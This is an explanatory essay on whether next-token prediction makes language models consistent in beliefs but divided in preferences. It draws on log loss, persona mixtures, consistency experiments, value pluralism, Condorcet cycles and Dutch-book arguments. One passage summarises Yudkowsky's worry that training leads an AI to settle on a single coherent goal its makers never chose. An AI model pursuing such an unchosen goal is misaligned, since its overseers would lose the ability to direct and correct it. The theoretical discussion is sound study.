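# Coherent world models and incoherent preferences in systems trained by prediction

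## What predictive training rewards, and two kinds of coherence

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train one by running an enormous amount of existing text through the network and repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. This is called predictive training, or pre-training, and it is the first stage in building systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

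The training text comes from millions of people who share one world. Their descriptions of rivers, bones and train timetables mostly have to agree because they describe the same things, but their goals can conflict. A landlord and a tenant, for example, can agree on every fact about a flat and still want opposite things for it. So a network that learns to predict all of these people might end up with one consistent picture of the world and no single stable set of goals. Whether it does depends on what the training rewards and on what "consistent" means, which is harder to define than it seems.

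### Log loss

Predictive training usually scores a model by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set out what this score adds up to. Write p for the frequencies with which human writers continue a given passage, and q for the model's probabilities. Then, averaging over what the writers might put next,

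expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, H(p) = Σ p(w) log 1/p(w), is the entropy of the text. It measures how unpredictable the next word w is even to someone who knows the writers' habits perfectly. The second, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the model's distribution q and the true distribution p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Training changes q but not p, so the score can't fall below H(p), and it reaches H(p) only when q matches p. After "The food was", an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), a model scores best by spreading its probability over "delicious", "expensive", "bland" and the rest in the proportions in which people write them, and it gains nothing by deciding what the food was like.

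Predictive training rewards knowledge that narrows down the next word. Arora and Goyal use a well-known test sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Grammar allows "they" to be either group, but any adult reader knows it means the councilmen. If a question about the sentence follows and the model splits its probability evenly between the two groups, it incurs one bit of avoidable loss, where a person would incur none. To avoid that loss, the model needs to encode something about demonstrations and councilmen.

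When people contradict each other, however, the best predictor reproduces their mistakes at exactly the rate they make them. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 80% of the passages that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 20% say Sydney. A model that assigns those same probabilities has an average loss of 0.72 bits. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% is closer to the truth, but its average loss is 1.34 bits because it incurs a large loss each time a passage says Sydney.

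The model can do better still if it can tell who is writing. Say that half of those passages come from atlases, which always have Canberra, and half from a forum where 40% of the posts have Sydney. A model that distinguishes the two can give Canberra a probability of 100% in the atlases and 60% on the forum, which lowers its average loss to 0.49 bits. It still reproduces the contradiction, but in a way that depends on the context.

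### Base models, personas and post-training

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, compares a base model, which is a network that has had only predictive training, to an author who has to work out the psychology of the characters. To continue a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum, the network needs some model of what the speakers want and how they talk. These characters are personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still be a single persona, as long as their values stay the same. Because those values persist, inferring the persona makes the speaker's next sentence easier to predict. The speaker's beliefs should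 also count among these characteristics, since a doctor and a homeopath will finish the same sentence differently.

If z stands for a persona, one can write the model's output as a conditional mixture, a weighted set of personas whose weights depend on the context:

P(text | context) = Σ P(z | context) × P(text | z, context)

where the sum runs over the personas. *R²A* (2026) uses a formula of this form for AI assistants, and adds that it describes what the model does and need not correspond to separate parts inside the network. That caution matters, because any distribution at all fits the formula for some choice of z. The formula has empirical content only if the personas are few and stable enough to be worth naming.

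Hardly anyone talks to a base model, because developers first turn it into an assistant through post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the common methods: further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers steer the model, and training against a written specification of good conduct. Most published experiments use assistants, which makes their results harder to use as evidence about predictive training. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with RLHF versions of them. The RLHF versions were worse at predicting every kind of text the researchers tried, including chat data much like the data used to tune them, and they remained worse after extra predictive training on the same text. An assistant is therefore no longer a pure predictor. However,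 *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in predictive training in the network's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it processes a text. It also reports that pushing a post-trained model along those early directions still changes its character. Some of what researchers find in an assistant was therefore there before post-training, and they have to establish how much in each experiment.

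### Two kinds of coherence

Epistemic coherence is consistency among beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of incoherence: believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not. Degrees of belief can also be inconsistent. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 90% and the chance of no rain at 60% breaks the rules of probability, which require the two to add up to 100%. Coherent beliefs can still be false. Someone who thinks the earth is flat, and has adjusted every other opinion to fit, may be perfectly consistent.

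Practical coherence is consistency among preferences and choices, so that they fit one stable ranking of outcomes. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea has no such ranking, because they prefer another drink to whichever one is ranked first. Discussions often fail to distinguish practical coherence from coherence among beliefs, partly because of coherence theorems, which are said to show that agents who violate certain consistency conditions do worse by their own standards. But a person can have one kind without the other, and someone with these circular preferences may still have entirely consistent and accurate beliefs about the drinks.

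### What "coherent beliefs" can mean

The architecture guarantees one kind of coherence. The last step of the network turns its scores into next-token probabilities, which are never negative and add up to one, and multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the text. For texts of any fixed length, the results obey the axioms of probability, even before training, when the network still produces gibberish.

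But these are probabilities of strings, and a belief is about the world. As far as the axioms go, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are two different strings, and both may be common. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way across. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model, add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting (call the total A) and of all the ways of dissenting (D), and take the model's degree of belief in p to be

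cr(p) = A / (A + D)

The degree of belief in not-p then comes from a different question, and so from a different next-token distribution. No axiom about strings relates the two distributions. They conclude that a base model trained on sufficiently contradictory text might well give both p and not-p a probability above 50%.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) took 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight chat model, whether a given label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to one. Measured from the first token of each answer, their sum differed from one by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the average difference was 0.122, so the size of the inconsistency depends on how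 the model is asked.

Other models do far better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven on the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), where z is some hidden fact about the case. For example, a model might see a news source's track record and then be asked separately how probable the source's claim is, how probable it is that the source is careful, and how probable the claim is if the source is careful and if it is careless. The first answer should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probabilities that the source is careful or careless. The average discrepancy was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed larger discrepancies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. All these systems assign valid probabilities to strings, but not all of them give consistent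 answers. Because they have all been through post-training, the results don't show how much of the consistency or inconsistency comes from predictive training.

Purely predictive networks can fail in the same way. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained three networks from scratch on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, with next-token prediction as the only objective. The next turn that the networks rated most probable was legal nearly 100% of the time. Yet two routes that reach the same corner, bound for the same destination, should allow the same continuations, and on a test of this the networks scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50 out of 1. The researchers drew the street map implied by the best network's routes, and it had streets running in physically impossible directions. They prove that a model that was exactly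 right about every legal next step would have recovered the true map, but a model that is almost exactly right might not. The decomposition of log loss describes the best possible predictor, and real networks fall short of it.

The remaining sense concerns the network's internal representations. Researchers study these with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, distinguish coherence, meaning consistency across logically related sentences, from uniformity, which requires the network to mark truth in the same way whether the subject is the location of cities or the size of numbers. (Work on "truth directions" looks for such a mark.) A network could represent geography and arithmetic in different formats and still answer consistently about each, so consistent answers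 do not prove a shared representation. A shared representation does not guarantee consistent answers either. In the taxi experiment, a probe could read the current intersection in more than 90% of cases, yet the implied map was incoherent. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, extracted probabilities from models' internal representations that were more coherent than the ones the models stated. Their method imposed the probability axioms during extraction, so some of that coherence was built in. The extracted values were also close to the true probabilities, which is more telling.

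Researchers disagree about whether a base model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that in general it does not. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a base model's internal states are defective only if they predict text badly, so nothing obliges the model to be consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein think this kind of argument wrongly infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet in some domains humans track the truth as a means to that end. The two camps are partly answering different questions, since one can measure whether a base model is consistent even if nothing obliges it to be.

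### What "incoherent preferences" can mean

The tea drinker's cycle is incoherence within one context, because no ranking fits the preferences that one person has at one moment. A ghostwriter who drafts a speech for a trade union on Monday and one for the employers on Tuesday is a different case. Each speech expresses a stable ranking of outcomes, but the two rankings are incompatible, and the drafts don't show which of them, if either, is hers. A street atlas is a third case, since it contains a great deal of information but has no preferences.

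People have all three in mind when they call a language model's preferences incoherent. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that such models clearly have preferences, which is the atlas view. Marks and colleagues say that attributing goals to the network may be a mistake but attributing them to the characters in the text it generates is sensible, which is close to the ghostwriter view. The claim that prediction unifies beliefs but not values concerns the ghostwriter's kind of incoherence, in which different contexts produce different stable rankings. This claim does not require cycles, so a model that never produced one would not be a counterexample.

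Inconsistent preferences and a mixture of consistent ones are harder to tell apart in an experiment than in theory. Suppose a model has three personas with equal weight. One ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the last C over A over B. Each is consistent. But if the context leaves open which persona is speaking, the model picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three, which is a cycle. An experimenter who found this cycle might report that the model has no stable preferences, even though each persona has them.

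Log loss scores a sentence about the boiling point of water and a sentence about who deserves a pay rise by the same formula. It rewards a model for reproducing a flat-earther's geography as much as for reproducing a landlord's greed. If a model's beliefs and values differ in coherence, the cause must therefore lie in the text or in how networks learn from it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest one such cause in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They find it implausible, at least for larger models, that a network simulates only a single author at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor must also model the world around the author.

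There are three positions on how predictive training affects a model's beliefs and values. The first is that it pushes the model towards a single picture of the world, because everyone who wrote the training text lives in the same world, but leaves the writers' different aims separate. The second is that beliefs stay divided too, with the model keeping different pictures of the world for different speakers or subjects, much as it keeps different aims. The third is that both beliefs and values become unified, so that a sufficiently capable model develops one stable ranking of outcomes across all contexts.

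## The view that prediction unifies beliefs but not values

Some people expect predictive training to unify a model's beliefs but leave its values divided. They rely on a difference between conflicting statements of fact and conflicting wants. If a landlord writes that the rent is £900 and his tenant writes that it is £800, at least one of them is wrong, but they can want opposite things and both tell the truth about what they want. The best case for this view combines several arguments that different people made for different purposes, and some of these arguments support only one of its two claims.

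### One world behind the text

Hubinger and colleagues compare training text to camera footage. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that leads from events in the world to what people put on the internet, and then to what developers collect, filter and split into tokens. To predict the next frame of a film, one needs to know about the objects in the room, including those out of shot, because they may affect what the camera records later. They argue that a good predictor of text similarly needs internal variables that represent the state of the world, and a model of how that state turns into text.

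Sharing one such picture among all the authors takes less storage than keeping a separate one for each. Suppose a thousand people write about the same town, and predicting any one of them well takes 10,000 facts about it. A network that stored those facts separately for each author would need ten million entries, while one that stored them once, plus a list of 50 mistakes for each author, would need 60,000.

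A network could make the same saving for values by storing a typical set of aims and each author's departures from it, so the saving doesn't by itself separate beliefs from values. The more important difference is that facts affect the text both through what people believe and through what happens to them. Say someone posts that she is leaving to catch the 9.15 bus, when the bus goes at 9.05. A model needs her false belief to predict when she leaves the house, but it needs the real timetable to predict her next post, in which she complains that she missed the bus. It needs the same timetable for every other passenger. What she writes also depends on what she and other people want, but there is no further goal, common to all the passengers, that affects what happens to her when her own aims differ from it.

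Marks and colleagues give an example in which a model has to keep track of one set of facts and two characters' competing aims. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job as vice-president, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. He gives her a lukewarm reference. A network that blended their aims, or lost track of what Linda didn't know, would predict the ending badly.

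The model must also infer which aims apply. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as inferring backwards from a text to whatever probably produced it. Suppose a prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, a model might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If its information includes the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there has been an earthquake. The aims a model attributes to someone therefore depend on its beliefs about the facts, so accurate beliefs also help it infer aims.

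Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in detail and more distant things roughly, because modelling more of the world brings diminishing returns in prediction. They are describing what a very good predictor would need, and they list other things that a language model might turn out to be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics. The Manhattan taxi networks, with their impossible streets, look closer to that. They claim less about values, but they think that people can steer a predictor towards many different aims, which fits the idea that prediction doesn't commit a model to any one of them.

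### The web of truth

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related argument in an interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024). He said that the base model of Claude 3 Opus could add 20-digit numbers with about 99.9% accuracy, although the arithmetic on the internet is less accurate. He argued that this happens because a single procedure produces all the right answers, and a network can learn that procedure more easily than a complicated rule for being right 90% of the time. He also described a "relatively simple web of truth", in which true things connect with each other and lies do not.

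Under log loss, the ideal predictor reproduces people's mistakes at the rate they make them, but a network that always gave its most probable answer could still be right almost every time if those mistakes differ from one another. For example, if writers get a 20-digit sum right 90% of the time and their mistakes scatter over thousands of different answers, each wrong answer has only a tiny probability. By contrast, people who think Sydney is the capital of Australia all make the same mistake. Experiments on contradictory text can test whether training favours the truth when the errors agree with each other.

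People's aims differ systematically. Landlords, for example, quite reliably want higher rents, and a network that treated this as noise around some correct preference would get worse at predicting landlords.

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, the philosopher Queloz (2025) asks how far Amodei's web extends. He calls a body of truths systematic if they are consistent and support each other, so that you can infer some of them from the rest. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a three-by-three grid contains a single x. If you know that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column.

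A learner can use systematic truths to fill gaps in this way, and also to correct errors. Queloz compares correcting errors to the work of a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. The story may be internally consistent, but eventually it will probably contradict something the detective knows for certain.

Inference can also spread errors. In classical logic, anyone who knows that P is true can infer "P or not-Q", whatever Q is. If they then accept the falsehood not-P, they have to accept not-Q as well, so a single falsehood can overturn any truth. Queloz warns that a model might build a web of falsehoods from one mistake in this way. Consistency alone doesn't identify the true web, and he suggests that trusted sources could break ties between equally consistent ones.

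Queloz says that all this concerns what a model could do in principle. He thinks that in practice, predictive training produces only a rudimentary sensitivity to consistency, which holds within a sentence or perhaps a paragraph but breaks down over longer passages. He adds that some of the contradictions in the training text end up in the model. Potash's tests found that some newer assistants answer far more consistently than this would suggest, but those assistants have also had post-training.

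### Conflicts of belief and conflicts of value

Queloz argues that truths about values are much less systematic than truths about geography. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, because both are places on one Earth. You can infer much less about how much kindness matters from how much honesty matters. Queloz relies on value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, that they can conflict, and that no common unit or fixed order of priority settles every conflict. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that our evaluative beliefs are "not part of the attempt to describe a single world".

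Queloz draws on Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "Ethical Consistency" to explain what happens when values conflict. Suppose you believe that a shop closes at six, and then see a sign on the door that says five. The conflict is evidence that at least one of the beliefs is wrong, and you become less confident until you find out which to drop. Suppose instead that you break a promise to a friend in order to look after a sick parent. You may be sure that you did the right thing and still regret breaking the promise, because the promise still matters. Similarly, wanting both to go out and to stay in doesn't show that either desire is mistaken.

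If this is right, a network that has to predict where Australia's parliament meets has a reason to rely less on one of two sources, such as an atlas and a forum, that disagree about the capital. It has no such reason to discount what either a trade union or an employer wants in a dispute over pay.

Value pluralism is controversial, however. Utilitarians think that all values are forms of one thing, and on the Kantian view that Queloz discusses, real moral obligations never conflict. If either is right, truths about values may be systematic. On the factual side, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has argued that even scientific truths form a patchwork and not a single system. Queloz replies that her patches are all about the same material world, and that ethics and politics have no equivalent common basis.

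Even if Queloz is right, it doesn't follow that a model's own preferences stay divided. He concludes that it will be harder for models to represent truths about values, but what a system represents is separate from what it prefers. A chess program consistently pursues one goal and represents nothing about ethics. A historian can describe a dozen rival moral codes without feeling torn between them. Pluralists are also concerned with conflicts among a single person's values, whereas a conditional mixture contains the aims of different people. And a pluralist who thinks honesty and kindness have no common scale may still choose between them so consistently that all her choices fit one ranking.

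Text can also lead to divided values more directly. Text about values might be very regular even if truths about values don't form a system. Someone who has read a few editorials in a socialist newspaper can predict fairly well what it will print about inheritance tax. This regularity holds within a single persona, such as the newspaper's, but not across personas, so a network that uses it to predict text has to keep the personas separate.

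Queloz mentions an opposing worry from Sorensen and colleagues (2024), that systems which fit averages to huge amounts of data will erase conflicts between values instead of learning them. Log loss works against this because it rewards a model for reproducing disagreements.

### What the training signal corrects

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. It gives another reason to expect training to affect a system's beliefs and goals differently. When a system has a wrong belief or a faulty way of forming beliefs, Yudkowsky writes, reality "hits back" at its wrong predictions, and training corrects the fault. There is something like a single answer to what the world is like, and training pushes systems towards it.

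He argues that goals differ from beliefs because many different goals are each coherent and stable on reflection. Feedback from reality doesn't correct a goal that leads to good scores in training but would lead to different outcomes in other situations. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it produced people who understand the world well enough to travel to the Moon but use contraception.

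Predictive training corrects a network only against text, so reality affects it only through what people write, as when someone misses a bus and writes about it. This training also corrects the network's picture of what people want. If the network predicts that a landlord will offer to cut the rent, its loss will usually be high, because landlords rarely want to. But the training doesn't correct any goal that the network itself might have. Critics add that developers can choose a training signal that penalises bad conduct as well as bad predictions, in which case values might be easy to learn.

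Yudkowsky fears that a system will settle on a single coherent goal that its makers didn't choose, not that its values will stay divided. His argument would support the view that values stay divided only if there were some further reason to think that a predictor will not settle on any of the possible goals.

In the web forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the pseudonymous blogger DragonGod doubts that deep learning will produce systems that maximise a single fixed utility function, which gives every possible outcome a numerical score. DragonGod argues that people and animals don't work this way, and that their values are better understood as influences on decisions that vary with the context. DragonGod calls this low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments. A commenter replied that a model trained by prediction could still count as coherent, but only in the sense that it has preferences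 about its own next output in each context. These preferences would cover an enormous range of contexts but would never extend beyond the next token.

Suppose an agent has a cycle like the tea drinker's, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but cares only about giving certain answers to certain questions. It prefers to answer "A" when choosing between A and B, "B" between B and C, and "C" between C and A. These preferences concern three different situations, so they can't conflict. Someone could still take the agent's money through a cycle of trades, but the agent would have no preference about the money.

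An ideal predictor would have no stake in the outcome of any issue. It would write a union's speech in one context and the employer's in another, without preferring that either side win. If a real network picked up a few preferences of its own about the world, and something pushed it to make them consistent, the simplest change might be to tie each one to a context, as it already does with the preferences of the people it predicts. If it instead combined them into one overall goal and acted on that goal everywhere, it would predict badly whenever it had to continue text by people who want something else.

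The view that prediction unifies beliefs but not values is a conjecture about which solutions training finds easiest. It could also fail if something besides prediction selects among systems, since agents that accept cycles of trades at a net loss will lose resources to agents that don't. Any behaviour, even a random number generator's, is coherent in the sense that it fits some set of preferences about which output to give for which input. This falls short of practical coherence, because a predictor that is indifferent to outcomes has no ranking to choose between them.

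### Mixing beliefs and mixing choices

There is also a mathematical difference between beliefs and choices. Take several personas, each with coherent degrees of belief, and average them. If persona i gives the statement X a probability of Pᵢ(X) and has a weight of wᵢ, where the weights are never negative and add up to one, then the mixture's probability is

P(X) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(X)

The averaged probabilities always obey the rules of probability. The average of non-negative numbers is non-negative. If every persona gives a certainty a probability of one, so does the average. And if X and Y can't both be true, each persona's probability for "X or Y" is the sum of its probabilities for X and for Y, so the same holds for the averages. For example, if three equally weighted personas put the chance of rain at 90%, 60% and 30%, they put the chance of no rain at 10%, 40% and 70%. The averages are 60% and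 40%, which add up to 100%.

The mixture can also update on new evidence E if each persona's new weight is proportional to wᵢPᵢ(E), which shifts weight towards the personas that expected E. The weighted average of the personas' updated beliefs then equals the mixture's own updated beliefs. A conditional mixture does the same when the text so far shifts weight towards the personas that predicted it best.

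Choices are different. Here are the three equally likely personas from the earlier example, with the option that each of them picks.

| Persona's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Most frequent choice | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same kind of cycle in majority voting in the eighteenth century.

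An experimenter sees only the choices and not the personas, but there is a limit to what choices a mixture can produce. Consider the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". In any strict ranking, at least one of them is true and at most two are. If all three were true there would be a cycle, and if none were true there would be a cycle in the other direction. Averaging over the personas therefore gives

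1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The three personas in the table reach the upper limit of 2. An agent that had circular preferences and always acted on them would have a sum of 3. If a model picked A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, the sum would be 2.4, which no mixture of strict rankings with fixed weights could produce. At 60% each, the sum would be 1.8, and some mixture could produce that.

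Passing this test is weak evidence for a mixture, because three probabilities picked at random will pass two times in three. A longer list of options makes the test harder to pass, since ten options contain 120 different sets of three, each with its own sum to check. A model with only one ranking can also pass. If it ranks A over B over C and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9. But as long as such a model errs less than half the time on each question, its most frequent choices never form a cycle. A cycle in the most frequent choices, together with a sum of no more than 2, would therefore suggest several consistent personas rather than one that makes errors.

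A model can also fail the test when every persona is consistent, because the limits hold only if the personas' weights are the same for all three questions. Suppose "A or B?" always brings out the persona that likes A best, "B or C?" the one that likes B best, and "C or A?" the one that likes C best. The sum is then 3. This is a serious limitation, because the weights in a conditional mixture are supposed to change with the context. Experimenters can reduce the problem by using the same long introduction each time and listing all three options before every question. They also have to ask each question in both orders, because a model that always picked the first option would score 3 on the questions as worded here.

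Beliefs and choices contrast partly because beliefs are treated as matters of degree and choices as all-or-nothing. All-or-nothing beliefs can also be inconsistent in a mixture of personas. Suppose one persona thinks a flat is damp and noisy, another thinks it is damp but quiet, and a third thinks it is noisy but dry. Two of the three think it is damp and two think it is noisy, but only one thinks it is both. If we credited the model with believing whatever it asserted more than half the time, we would conclude that it believed the flat was damp, believed it was noisy, and denied that it was both.

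A model can average preferences without creating a cycle if they come in degrees. If each persona in the table gives two points to its favourite option, one to the next and none to the last, every option gets three points in total, and a three-way tie is a consistent ranking. If the first persona feels so strongly that it gives A ten points, the totals are 11 for A and 3 each for B and C, so A comes first. These points are utilities, and averaging utilities always gives a consistent ranking because numbers can always be put in order, with ties where they are equal.

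A mixture of coherent personas can have coherent preferences if it averages their utilities, but may not if it samples from their choices. Log loss favours sampling. If writers choose A over B two times in three, a model that matches them has an average loss of 0.92 bits. A model that averaged their utilities and gave each option 50% because the averages were equal would have a loss of 1 bit. If A's average were slightly higher and the model therefore gave A 99%, its loss would be 2.22 bits. Averaging would also require a common scale for how much a landlord and a tenant each care about the rent. A network doesn't need such a scale to predict what they will write, although developers might later push it towards one by training it to give everyone the same answer.

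## The view that beliefs stay divided too

The argument that people share a world but not their aims depends on a network using the shared part, which it may not do. An author's beliefs help to predict the next sentence in much the same way as the author's aims do, and a network that infers both from context could keep both separate for each author. It would then give Australia's capital as Canberra when continuing an atlas and as Sydney when continuing a careless forum post, for the same reason that it can write both a landlord's letter and the tenant's reply. Such a network would have no single belief about which city is the capital, just as it would have no side of its own between landlord and tenant.

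### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy version of this situation. Its world consists of simple propositions, such as that cats are mammals, and three types of author write about it. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each type writes a third of an encyclopedia. Every article has a single author and only lists things that its author believes.

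Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and used them to train an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text token by token and keeps a running summary of it, in this case 512 numbers long. Nothing in the articles indicated who had written them.

When he sampled new articles from the trained network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. The network had learned to keep to one author within an article, although two of its articles could contradict each other. A linear classifier trained on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy, which may be the highest possible. If each proposition is one token, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five propositions from the same set,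 which makes the article look like the work of an A or a B. O-types write a third of the articles, so no classifier could be right more than 97.9% of the time on average.

Andreas could also choose which type of author the network wrote as. When he set its initial state to the average of its states on A-type articles, 89% of its samples were A-type propositions and the rest were O-type.

Under the same assumptions, an ideal predictor would start an article by assigning a 50% probability to the next proposition coming from B's set. After one proposition from A's set, an A-type author is twice as likely as an O-type, and the probability of a B proposition falls to 1 in 6. After five, it is 1 in 66. The probability falls only because there is more evidence about who is writing, not because there is any new information about cats.

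Andreas concludes that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. The beliefs belong to the individual authors it models in context. In the toy world, the model's average over its authors on a disputed proposition reflects only the make-up of the committee. If the editors hired more B-type authors, the average would move towards B without any new evidence about the world. This is a reason not to treat the average as the model's own belief, even though it always obeys the rules of probability.

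Larger models also change their answers depending on who the author appears to be. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a test by Lin and colleagues made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of these prompts contained information about the questions. The model might have a different picture of the world for each author, or it might have one picture and answer from it only when the author seems to want to inform people. Andreas treats the result as a case of modelling authors' goals, which is closer to the second explanation, but the percentages are consistent with both.

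### Characters in superposition

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to conversation, again mainly with base models in mind. They describe a language model as a simulator that maintains a "superposition" of characters, in effect a conditional mixture. The mixture narrows as the conversation goes on, but the model never has to settle on one character.

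Shanahan and his co-authors use the game of twenty questions as an analogy. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a language model that has agreed to "think of an object" doesn't pick one. It only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. They think that, in the same way, the model doesn't pick one character to speak as. The characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own, "not even simulated versions".

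The analogy works less well for beliefs about the world. Nothing outside the game determines what the object is, so the model can't be right or wrong about it. The capital of France is a fact independent of the game, and Shanahan and his co-authors expect a model that plays a helpful assistant to answer "Paris". A model may therefore leave the object undecided and still have a settled belief about the capital of France.

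Another of their examples is a model that names France as the World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. A person who said this would be sincerely mistaken, whereas on their account the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. But the model couldn't play anyone who had learned of Argentina's win from the news. All its characters share this gap, so at least some of what a character can know depends on the network and not on the role. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), a later statement of the role-play view, says that talk of a conversational agent's "beliefs" will become increasingly appropriate, but that its goals still don't reflect any needs or desires of its own.

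The web forum post *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* argues that language models' beliefs are divided, without denying that they know a lot. It points out that people also use many models of the world. A biologist who wonders what a hormone will do, for example, uses rules of thumb about hormones and doesn't work through the underlying chemistry. The biologist is coherent because they know which model to use when. The post compares language models to improvising actors, who switch to whatever role the last line seems to call for. It suggests that a language model that can calculate the kinetic energy of a bludger (a flying ball in the Harry Potter books) probably has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality.

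A physicist objected in the comments that the answer shown in the post did say that bludgers belong to the Harry Potter universe, and that he would have answered in much the same way. He attributed invented facts to post-training that rewards a model for attempting an answer instead of admitting ignorance. The author replied that a language model does contain models of the world, but that they are "a bunch of fragments". That claim is more modest, and the bludger answer is poor evidence for it.

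### Dutch books and money pumps

A more formal argument starts from the difference between how likely a sentence is to be written and how likely it is to be true. People seldom write down the obvious. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) gives an example with a language of only four sentences: p, not-p, q, and "p or not-p". Suppose a model gives p and q a probability of one quarter each and not-p a probability of zero. That leaves one half for "p or not-p", which is always true. Anyone who treated these numbers as degrees of belief would accept a bet against "p or not-p" at odds of two to one and be certain to lose. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, where an agent's probabilities make each bet acceptable but the bets together guarantee a loss.

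The example only refutes a crude way of reading beliefs off a model. It doesn't apply to the method of Hofweber and colleagues, who ask the model a yes-or-no question. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that asking questions doesn't solve the problem. He allows that a model's probabilities for different answers may all derive from one orderly set of hypotheses, but claims that its answers will still be incoherent.

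His numbers fit a race with several horses, including a grey and a bay. Suppose the training text reflects three tipsters, each of whom is consistent, and a model assigns their answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| | Weight | Grey wins | Bay wins | Grey or bay wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tipster | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second tipster | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third tipster | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
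| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If you ask about each horse separately and the model gives its most probable answer, its answers match the first tipster's, 30% for the grey and 40% for the bay. If you ask for the probability that either horse wins, its answer is 30%, because the other two tipsters agree on that figure and together outweigh the first. Suppose the model bets at these prices on tickets that pay $100. It buys a ticket on the grey for $30 and one on the bay for $40, and sells a ticket on "grey or bay" for $30, so it is $40 down before the race. If either horse wins, it collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on another, and if neither wins, no ticket pays, so it loses $40 in every case.

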